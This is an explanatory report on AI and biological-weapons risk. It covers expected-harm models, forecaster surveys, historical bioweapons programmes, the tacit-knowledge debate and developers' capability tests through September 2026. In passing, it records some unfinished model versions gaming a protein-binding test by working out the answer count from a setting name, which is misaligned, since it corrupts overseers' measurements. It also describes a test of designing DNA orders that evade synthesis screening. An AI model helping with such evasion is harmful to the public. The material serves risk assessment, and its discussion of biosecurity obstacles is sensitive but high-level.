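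Anthropic applies its rating for known weapons to both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is measured here against other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The marginal figure falls close to zero once a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, while the absolute figure stays the same. Because the absolute figure assumes that all developers are like Anthropic, the actual risk from all AI models could be higher than either figure if some developers protect equally capable models less well.

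### Expected harm as a product

A simple formula turns the chain into a number:

**yearly expected harm = number of attempts per year × probability that every step succeeds × harm if it does**

The number of attempts covers the first two steps, wanting mass casualties and choosing this kind of weapon, and the probability covers the rest. The probability is the product of the chances of success at each remaining step, assuming the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

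In this example with invented numbers, two groups attempt an attack each year. Each group has a 1 in 2 chance of making a workable plan, 1 in 2 of obtaining materials, 1 in 10 of producing the weapon, 1 in 2 of releasing it effectively, and 2 in 5 of escaping detection. Multiplied together, these give each attempt a 0.5 percent chance of success. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. There would be about one successful attack per century, and no deaths in nearly every year.

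| Change (invented numbers) | Attempts a year | Chance that every step succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5% | 100 |
| Production succeeds twice as often | 2 | 1% | 200 |
| Production succeeds twice as often, but attackers escape detection half as often | 2 | 0.5% | 100 |
| Production succeeds twice as often, and planning and obtaining materials each rise from 1 in 2 to 3 in 4 | 2 | 2.25% | 450 |
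| Attempts double, with no change in skill | 4 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Attempts double and production succeeds twice as often | 4 | 1% | 400 |

Doubling the success rate at production doubles the total only if the other steps stay the same, and there are reasons to expect they won't. People who succeed at production only because of a model may be less careful than those who could have succeeded without it, and the police may catch a larger share of them. A good model might also help with planning and materials, in which case the improvements multiply. Doubling the number of attempts also doubles the total, even if nobody becomes more capable. Attempts and success rates may also rise together, since people are more likely to try something they expect to work.

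### The GovAI model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, applies a formula of this kind to a narrow case. It covers individuals or groups of up to five people who, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Because this excludes state programmes, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, Righetti suggests reading his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

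The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with enough money to try, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also manage the practical side without getting caught, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and for everyone else. He then compares today's values with a hypothetical future in which trials have shown that AI systems enable an extra 10 percent of the graduates to make an influenza virus and help people write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. He assumes no new safeguards in response.

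| Factor | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus: today / with AI | 20% / 40% | 1% / 11% | 0.1% / 1% |
| Could also manage the practical side | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million capable people a year: today / with AI | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

In both cases he assumes a 20 percent chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and about 2.5 million deaths if it does. The yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to 1.05 percent, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. (Multiplying the probabilities by 2.5 million gives nearly twice as many deaths. Righetti takes his results from 100,000 simulated draws across the range of each factor, which probably explains the gap.)

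The number of people capable of making a virus grows elevenfold in this scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti thinks non-biologists are much less likely to try. On his central values, biologists with PhDs account for nearly three quarters of today's risk, while science graduates account for about 60 percent of the risk in the AI scenario. The sevenfold rise also depends on Righetti's assumption that graduates and others would try twice as often once they knew that AI had improved their chances. If they tried no more often than today, his central values would give a little over a fourfold rise.

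The risk model accounts for persistence indirectly. Righetti estimates that about a third of attackers who start would still be working after three months, and that the share halves with each doubling of the time, to about 4 percent after two years. He drew on records of terrorist plots and a survey of experts, and checked the pattern against studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. If most attackers give up this early, an AI model that helped those who persist for a year would not raise the overall success rate much unless it also helped those who would otherwise stop after three to six months. This complicates Anthropic's assumption about time. If a project needs months of guidance, most people will abandon it, so an AI model that shortened the work could raise the risk more than one that only corrected mistakes.

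Righetti considers the evidence strong for two factors, the number of people and the deaths an epidemic would cause, where censuses and natural pandemics provide data. He considers it weak for laboratory success, the wish to attack and the chance that a release spreads. His figures are not entirely consistent. For science graduates, he puts the success rate of the practical step at 26 percent in the detailed tables, 33 percent in the summary and 50 percent in the text. Replacing 26 with 50 would nearly double that group's contribution.

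His 90 percent intervals are correspondingly wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 percent a year today and 0.15 to 12.75 percent with AI. AI still raises the risk in the model, even though the intervals overlap. Both calculations use the same estimate of the unknown number of would-be attackers, so if that estimate is too high, both results are too high. The sevenfold ratio is therefore less uncertain than either probability, provided that AI helps as much as the scenario assumes.

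Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median probabilities were 0.1 percent today, with 2,000 expected deaths a year, and 0.6 percent with AI, with 8,000 expected deaths a year. This gives some reassurance that Righetti's judgement isn't eccentric, but the reviewers had read his report, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just read.

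Righetti values an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The comparison is loose because his figure spreads the harm from a rare disaster over many years, while OpenAI's definition describes the harm that occurs.

### What the forecasters expected

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked directly for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rather than calculating it from separate factors. They also asked how that probability would change if AI reached each of 13 capabilities. According to the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, 78 percent of the experts had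 doctorates and 59 percent knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in virology experiments, and some of the other capabilities raised it by a similar amount. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent.

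Two measures together lowered that 1.25 percent estimate to 0.4 percent, removing about nine tenths of the added risk. First, AI companies would have to keep their most capable models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards. Second, companies that sell synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders by law. The measures apply to different steps of the chain, so someone who got past one would still face the other. No single AI developer could achieve this reduction alone, because it depends on legislation and on the absence of equally capable open-weight models.

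The medians do not show how much the experts disagreed, and the error bars that the Institute published with them show only how precisely the survey identified the middle answer. Righetti, who used parts of the same survey for his model, describes a wide spread. Respondents' estimates of how many science graduates per million would try to start an epidemic in a given year ranged from below 0.01 to 100. They also split into two camps on whether a pathogen suitable for such an attack was already known.

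Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025 (covered in "Tests of what the models can do"). The experts might put the risk from a model that only passes this test below 1.5 percent, because those who thought the capability was years away may have pictured a model that was also far better at everything else.

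A later survey by the Institute supports this caution. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the probability of an outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion of damage. Their median was again 0.3 percent, although an AI system had by then reached the capability that was expected to raise it to 1.5 percent. The two surveys had different respondents and wording, so the comparison is rough. A quarter of respondents to the later survey gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

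Parry and colleagues then told the respondents the result of a laboratory trial in which novices with access to language models did no better than novices who had only the internet. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. The answers also moved closer together, but this may reflect a wish to agree as much as better knowledge, because the respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result.

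The researchers also asked the forecasters about hypothetical future trials. If 25 percent of novices succeeded at the laboratory tasks with AI, against 5 percent without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent. The forecasters expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to only about double the total risk. This fits the formula, because laboratory work is only one step, many people who could complete it have no wish to kill anyone, and some of the outbreaks would be accidents.

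### Estimating something that has never happened

No one has yet caused an epidemic of this kind deliberately, so nobody can check these forecasts against past outcomes. Waiting will not help much either. If the true risk is 0.3 percent a year, the chance of twenty years without an event is 94 percent, and if it is 1.5 percent, the chance is still 74 percent. Twenty years without an event would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.3 to 1, and it would take roughly 190 such years to favour it by 10 to 1. AI and the risk will both change long before then. Righetti cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, for the same point, that checking predictions of rare attacks against the past reveals little about their accuracy. He notes that two researchers who estimated the risk of nuclear terrorism with similar models came to vastly different conclusions.

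*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that assessing whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it, and found that existing research was young and often speculative. The quantified models have since made the threat models much more explicit, but even single steps remain difficult to test. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed out that biological data are uncertain, results vary between places and environments, and tacit knowledge is hard to measure, which makes AI's contribution hard to quantify.

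Researchers can still test parts of the chain, as they did in the laboratory trial. Expertise in biology did not make people good at predicting the trial's outcome. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of novices with AI to complete the three main tasks, but only about 5 percent did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent, and superforecasters were closest, with 16 percent. The 15 people who predicted the trial best also gave a somewhat lower outbreak risk than the rest, 0.18 percent, and later reduced it to 0.10 percent. These results are a reason to give less weight to high estimates that rely on experts' intuitions about novices, but not a strong one, because the groups were small and skill at forecasting a trial may not carry over to forecasting a catastrophe.

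The agreement between the estimates is also weaker support than it looks, because they draw on the same people and judgements. Righetti co-wrote the 2025 survey and used it in his model. Anthropic's statement that preliminary analysis suggests AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks cites Righetti's paper. His 0.15 percent covers only lone attackers and epidemics above 10,000 deaths, while the surveys' 0.3 percent covers a wider set of causes and a higher number of deaths, so the two figures are compatible but don't confirm each other.

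Intent to attack will probably remain the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti expects further public research to reduce this uncertainty less than uncertainty about the other factors, though intelligence agencies with private information might do better. Public records miss plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotters abandoned. They show about one ricin case every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison, over thirty times as many. If records undercounted attempts at epidemic weapons to the same degree, the expected deaths in his model would also be thirty times higher, even if AI's abilities stayed the same. But those hidden attempts would all have failed, which would be a reason to lower the estimated chance of success.

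## What past attacks and weapons programmes show

Terrorists and governments have tried to make biological weapons before, and their records show what kept them from causing mass casualties. A language model can explain and advise, but it can't supply a dangerous sample, a well-run team or the wish to kill. Models could therefore raise the risk a great deal if earlier attempts failed for lack of information, but less if they failed for other reasons.

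### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s, ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalypse was coming and eventually decided that his followers should hasten it. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the group spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes.

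Japanese investigators concentrated on Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons, which had caused the casualties. Much of what outsiders know about the group's biological work therefore comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). The paper draws on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

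The group worked on botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and on anthrax. The head of the biological work had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the group released large quantities of the material it had produced, around Tokyo and near two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, the material harmed no one, including members who accidentally exposed themselves.

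Bleek thinks the most plausible explanation is that Aum never had a harmful form of either bacterium. He thinks that even if it had, the group would have failed because it would have struggled to grow the organisms, avoid infecting its own members and spread the product effectively. It was short of materials, partly because it feared that purchases from ordinary suppliers could be traced back to it. It also lacked skill, since its chief biologist had trained on viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria.

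Organisation may have mattered as much as either. Aum had a short attention span and gave technical problems little thought. It released its supposed toxin even though mice exposed to it had shown no ill effects. A good adviser, human or AI, might have helped a patient group find the fault, but Aum went ahead despite its own test result.

Aum was never limited by a lack of intent. It kept trying after each failure, and the police did little to discourage it. When neighbours complained about the smell from one release, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the group's best-known attack, on 20 March 1995, when members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured.

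When he presented the study, Richard Danzig, the former US Navy Secretary who led it, explained why the two programmes differed. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. If he is right, written advice from a model would help an attacker more with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Developers still put biology first because they rank the weapons by the damage each could do, whereas Danzig was comparing how easy they are to make.

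### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted at least five envelopes containing anthrax spores to American senators and news organisations. At least 22 people became infected and five of them died. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) attributes the attack to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute. Genetic analysis linked the spores to a batch he had created and maintained. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

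If the attribution is correct, the attacker had almost everything Aum lacked. He had the organism, the equipment and, in the investigators' view, considerable skill, and he worked alone. A language model would have helped him little. A capability threshold that concerns only novices would not cover someone like him.

Ivins's aims probably limited the number of deaths. The letters to the senators said that they contained anthrax, and those to the news organisations told the reader to take penicillin, advice that someone trying to kill as many people as possible would be unlikely to give. The Department of Justice suggests that Ivins's life's work was likely to fail unless something unexpected happened.

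Even so, the letters contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and two large sorting centres stayed closed for more than two years. About 32,000 people started taking antibiotics, according to the National Academies' review of the science behind the investigation. The FBI and postal inspectors spent seven years on the case, looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects and for a time closely investigated another Army scientist, whom they later cleared. Avoiding detection was thus less of an obstacle than one might expect, given how few people had access to the batch.

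### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had far greater resources than either. Much of its programme ran through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with thousands of employees, many of whom did not know the purpose of their work. The country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. It nevertheless went on to produce hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and scores of tons of smallpox and plague, according to press coverage of a defector's claims cited by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of a book on the subject.

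Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the biodefence scholar who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons*, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes Vector, a core Soviet facility founded in the 1970s. Its director, a famous smallpox specialist, recruited leading virologists from the local university. They still spent about five years learning weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another facility taught them. Veterans of the American programme, which had no one to learn from, told her that it needed about two decades.

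The Soviet programme's main limit was organisation. It had enough materials and scientific talent, and the money to give staff time to acquire skill. Eden and colleagues describe how rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led staff to focus on following "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results. The programme still produced weapons, but at enormous cost.

No confirmed attack used Soviet biological weapons, so the lack of mass casualties reflects a decision by the Soviet leadership, not an inability to cause harm. The programme's best-known victims died in an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk that was not part of Biopreparat and killed at least 66 people.

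### Why published instructions did not carry skill

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts underestimate these difficulties because they learned to think about proliferation from nuclear weapons. Tracking materials makes sense for nuclear weapons, since fissile material is the main obstacle to making them. For biological weapons, in her view, the main obstacle is knowledge, but many officials concluded that the weapons must be easy to make because the materials and equipment are dual use and widely sold.

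She is referring mostly to tacit knowledge. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, she distinguishes know-how that people could put into words, but usually discover only by working together, from know-how too unconscious or complex to put into words. The second kind takes long collaboration to pass on. Skills for working with living organisms are even harder to pass on because organisms react to small differences in handling and surroundings, and skill with one transfers poorly to another.

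One of her examples comes from Kathleen Vogel, who studies how laboratories and intelligence analysts produce knowledge. A young Belgian researcher spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a single step of a virus experiment, one that textbooks describe and universities teach. He could do it by the end of the year but not after he returned to Belgium, perhaps because of some difference in local conditions that nobody had measured. Even the New York laboratory sometimes failed without knowing why.

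Another example comes from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such good measurements of the quality of sapphire that some Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the scientists visited a British laboratory and showed how he did it. He hung the sapphire from a thread greased with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The British team practised for about a year before matching the Soviet results.

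The American and Soviet programmes both suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that Aum also lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Teams held some of the knowledge collectively, so a defector or hired expert could take only part of it. She had once supported Western projects to keep former Soviet scientists at their old institutes, but she came to believe that in some places these projects had preserved dangerous expertise by keeping the teams together.

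In her article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), which preceded the book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy also hinders weapons programmes by restricting the flow of knowledge. A group that divides its members into cells to avoid discovery also prevents them from learning from one another. An AI model could ease this problem, since someone who consults a model needs to trust fewer colleagues. It could also create a new risk of discovery if the developer monitors its use.

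Experts can overlook these obstacles because they have already overcome them. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the stages. At each one he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and he finally conceded that it was not so simple. The virologists whom Parry and colleagues surveyed made a similar mistake about novices.

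Her evidence shows that documents failed to transfer skill, but those documents could not answer questions. A scientist whose experiment failed could reread the instructions or find a colleague. A language model is more like the colleague, at least for problems the user can describe.

### The reply from Brent and McKelvey

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and so create a false sense of security. In the paper's first version, they went further and called it a mistake to assume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. They list what they call elements of success for a technical project, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a language model can put these into words.

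Their historical example is the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Behring Breivik, who made explosives for his 2011 attack without formal training. His case shows that a determined amateur can teach himself difficult practical work from written sources. But making explosives is chemistry, which Danzig, in contrast to biology, likens to following a recipe, so the case is weak evidence about growing living organisms. Breivik's manifesto also recommended anthrax, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any.

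Brent and McKelvey's evidence about biology comes from conversations with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. They report that all three models gave accurate guidance for a demanding laboratory task with a known virus. This counts against claims that models only repeat what any search would find. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had concluded in December 2024 that public models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond internet access. The conversations can't show that a beginner could have followed the models' guidance, which is what the tacit-knowledge argument is about.

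An October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which models were better than 94 percent of the experts tested at solving problems with virology procedures, using knowledge that virologists consider rare. Presumably, much of that knowledge can be put into words but is seldom written down. If models now have it, they have removed part of the barrier that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described. The need for knowledge that can't be put into words may remain. The sapphire trick can be described in one sentence, yet skilled physicists who had seen a demonstration still needed a year of practice.

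Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that new technology removes the obstacle. She argues that new tools, including AI, need new expertise to solve the problems they create, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. Her argument is strong for laboratory equipment and specialised software but weaker for chatbots, which can also explain how to use the other tools. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a sympathetic summary of her book, limits its agreement to "current technology".

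An experiment with harmless organisms could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would give beginners a real laboratory and several months, let some of them use a current AI model, and record why each attempt failed. If those with the model succeeded much more often, Brent and McKelvey would be right about the skills involved. If they failed after wrong advice, a better model might fix the problem. If they failed after correct advice, that would support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, especially if the same people succeeded once an experienced scientist worked beside them. Short trials favour her side somewhat, because they leave little time for practice.

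Laboratory trials have begun to test parts of this (see "Controlled trials with people"), but they can't easily reproduce secrecy, fear of arrest or quarrels within a group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the practical risk remains substantially uncertain, partly because of material barriers and the difficulty of such studies.

### What a low base rate can and cannot show

The base rate of biological attacks by terrorists, meaning how often they have happened in the past, is very low. After the Aum attack, several senior American officials and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back at these predictions about 25 years later and finds that they had not come true.

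The record is good evidence against the most alarming of those forecasts. If the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack had been 10 percent every year, the probability of thirty years without one would have been about 4 percent. At 5 percent a year, that probability rises to 21 percent, and the record can't test the far lower estimates in the previous section.

The record of past attacks is an even weaker guide to the size of a future one. In an invented example, 99 attacks in 100 kill five people each and the remaining one kills 100,000. The average is then about 1,005 deaths per attack, almost all of them from the single large one. Someone who had seen ten attacks would have a 90 percent chance of having seen only small ones, and would then estimate the average at five. The real sample is even smaller. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or biological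 weapons in aerosol form, Aum's and the 2001 letters. The two had almost nothing in common, and neither is a good guide to what a more careful attacker would do.

States had more money and better scientists than any terrorist group, yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as having succeeded, and only to a limited extent. The difficulties of state programmes make it harder to believe that a small group could succeed with a little extra information. However, these programmes were trying to build arsenals for war, often with several different agents, and a terrorist could settle for much less.

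Every past attempt took place without a capable AI adviser, which further weakens the record as a guide to future attacks. How far to raise the old rate depends on what kept it low. If most would-be attackers failed because they lacked explanation and troubleshooting, the record could soon be badly out of date. It would remain a better guide if few people wanted to use such weapons, or if most groups were as disorganised as Aum. Earlier advances in biology also prompted warnings. Eden asked in 2016 whether the tacit-knowledge argument would survive gene editing, and no publicly known attack has used gene editing since. This is only modestly reassuring, because gene editing still required a trained user. Recent plots involving chatbots (see "Recorded use of AI by terrorists and violent individuals") are too few to establish a new rate.

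## Tests of what the models can do

Developers test each model before release to try to learn how good an adviser it is, since history cannot show this. They give it written exams and longer tasks that involve software tools, and have specialists question it for hours or days. These methods are quicker and cheaper than trials that compare people working with and without a model, but none measures the ability to make a weapon.

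### Knowledge examinations

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote the questions, most of which ask why an experiment went wrong. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and offers four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

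OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1 percent, and that the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 percent. The experts could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent, twice the experts' average. By September 2026 the best models scored about 58 percent.

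Strict marking explains much of why the experts averaged only 22 percent, since they got credit for a question only if they judged every statement in it correctly. Suppose every question had five statements and an expert judged each one correctly 74 percent of the time. The expert would get all five right on only 22 percent of the questions (0.74⁵). A model that judged 90 percent of the statements correctly would score 59 percent. The model does outperform the experts, but its lead on each statement is smaller than the overall scores suggest. Strict marking is still defensible, because one false belief can ruin an experiment.

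Small differences in score between models mean very little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that scores changed when the company updated its software for running the test. Claude Opus 5 dropped from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Developers don't all use the same questions. OpenAI's set has 322, while *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 in the full test and leaves out the 172 that need images.

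LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more ordinary laboratory work. Anthropic uses four of its parts, which test reading scientific figures, understanding protocols (written laboratory procedures), handling DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four.

Models do worse when they have to supply the answer themselves. OpenAI turned 108 of the protocol questions into short-answer questions and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates. The 80th-percentile scientist scored 54 percent and GPT-6 Astra 41 percent. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench that also uses open answers, reports that accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percent depending on the model. This matters for the threat model because someone whose experiment has failed has no list of possible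 causes to choose from.

Models may also have seen public protocols, and discussions of them, in training. To avoid this, OpenAI asked scientists to write down procedures they had used themselves and to change several steps of any that came from a publication. The scientists then invented mistakes for the model to find. Astra scored 48 percent on these 156 questions, against 36.4 percent for the 80th-percentile expert, so memorised text can't account for all of its ability. Oddly, Astra beat strong experts on unpublished procedures but lost to them on well-known ones. This may be because the two expert groups had only 12 and 19 members and answered different questions.

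Even a perfect score would not show that a model could help a beginner with the same problem, because the examiner has already noticed what went wrong and described it. A beginner may not notice that the cells look unhealthy, or may report the wrong detail to the model.

### Agent tasks on harmless stand-ins

An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, searching databases, writing programs and correcting its own mistakes. Agent tasks can therefore test whether a model can finish a piece of work, not just answer questions about it. Testers usually replace the dangerous part with something harmless that requires similar skills.

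Anthropic tests RNA design with a problem from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Dyno supplies a set of RNA sequences with a score for each, but doesn't reveal what the score measures. The model has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Claude Mythos 5.1 did better than the person at the 75th percentile in both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts predicted scores better than the best human had.

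The test's data are unpublished, so nobody can have memorised the answers, and the human comparison is unusually strong. But Anthropic says success on the test is necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences, which it sees as an early step towards many possible threats. The test covers one RNA problem and doesn't measure the ability to grow, test or release an organism.

The time limit also affects the result. The people had two to three hours, and the model had two hours of tool use. When Anthropic allowed 24 hours and supplied eight earlier attempts by another model, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. A well-funded weapons team would work for longer than two hours. OpenAI therefore treats all its test results as a lower bound on what a model could do with better prompting, further training or more time.

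Automatic marking causes other problems. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to design DNA orders that could get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic admits that the marking may reject designs that would work and pass some that would not produce a functioning virus, and it plans to drop the test. OpenAI has retired a test that asked models to pick the proteins that would bind to a target, after finding that some unfinished versions of its model worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a setting in the test software.

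### Questioning by specialists

Unlike a fixed test, specialists can follow up a vague answer, notice a mistake that sounds plausible and change direction. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. The experts then rated the model's contribution on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer).

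The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. With so few ratings spread over most of the scale, the chemistry result is weak evidence. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

The specialists' comments are more useful than their ratings. They found the model very good at reviewing literature, choosing scenarios and planning logistics. But some of its quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures were guesses. Until a user challenged them, its answers also described practical obstacles as no problem. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while the others carried them into their plans. This suggests that a novice would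 get less from the model than an expert does, even though novices have more to learn.

In February, the specialists who questioned Claude Opus 4.6 complained that it invented citations. By September, Mythos 5.1 almost never did, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, an error that only someone familiar with the field would notice. Specialists still complain that the models seldom produce new ideas.

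Specialist questioning provides limited evidence because the panels are small and the specialists, who cannot set aside what they already know, are poor substitutes for beginners. Anthropic also ran most of these sessions on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The company suspects that this version had worse judgement than the finished model. If so, the specialists may have underrated Mythos 5.1.

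### Results from September 2026

The table gives the main results that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026, with the mark each company had set. For the tests on known weapons, the figure in brackets counts every refusal by GPT-6 Astra as a correct answer. For novel weapons, the table shows the better of the two results from Astra and its helpful-only version.

| Test | Model | Mark | Result |
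|---|---|---|---|
| **Known weapons** | | | |
| Virology Capabilities Test | GPT-6 Astra | 31% | 56% (63%) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 22.1% | 58% |
| Published protocols, short answers | GPT-6 Astra | 54% | 41% (45%) |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 63% (90%) |
| Unpublished protocols, short answers | GPT-6 Astra | 36.4% | 48% (63%) |
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, two agent tasks | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
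| DNA orders that pass screening | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| **Novel weapons** | | | |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | GPT-6 Astra | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Predicting the effect of changes to a human protein | GPT-6 Astra | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which animals' cells a virus can enter | GPT-6 Astra | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 9.40 | 12.58 |
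| RNA prediction and design | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Score of an existing protein model | Above |

One of OpenAI's results depends on how refusals are counted. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and refused, or only partly answered, another 16. Counting those 16 as wrong gives a score of 63 percent, below the mark of 80. Counting them as correct gives 90 percent, and leaving them out gives 86. OpenAI's choice to count them as correct is sensible, because someone who got past the model's refusal training would get answers to many of those questions.

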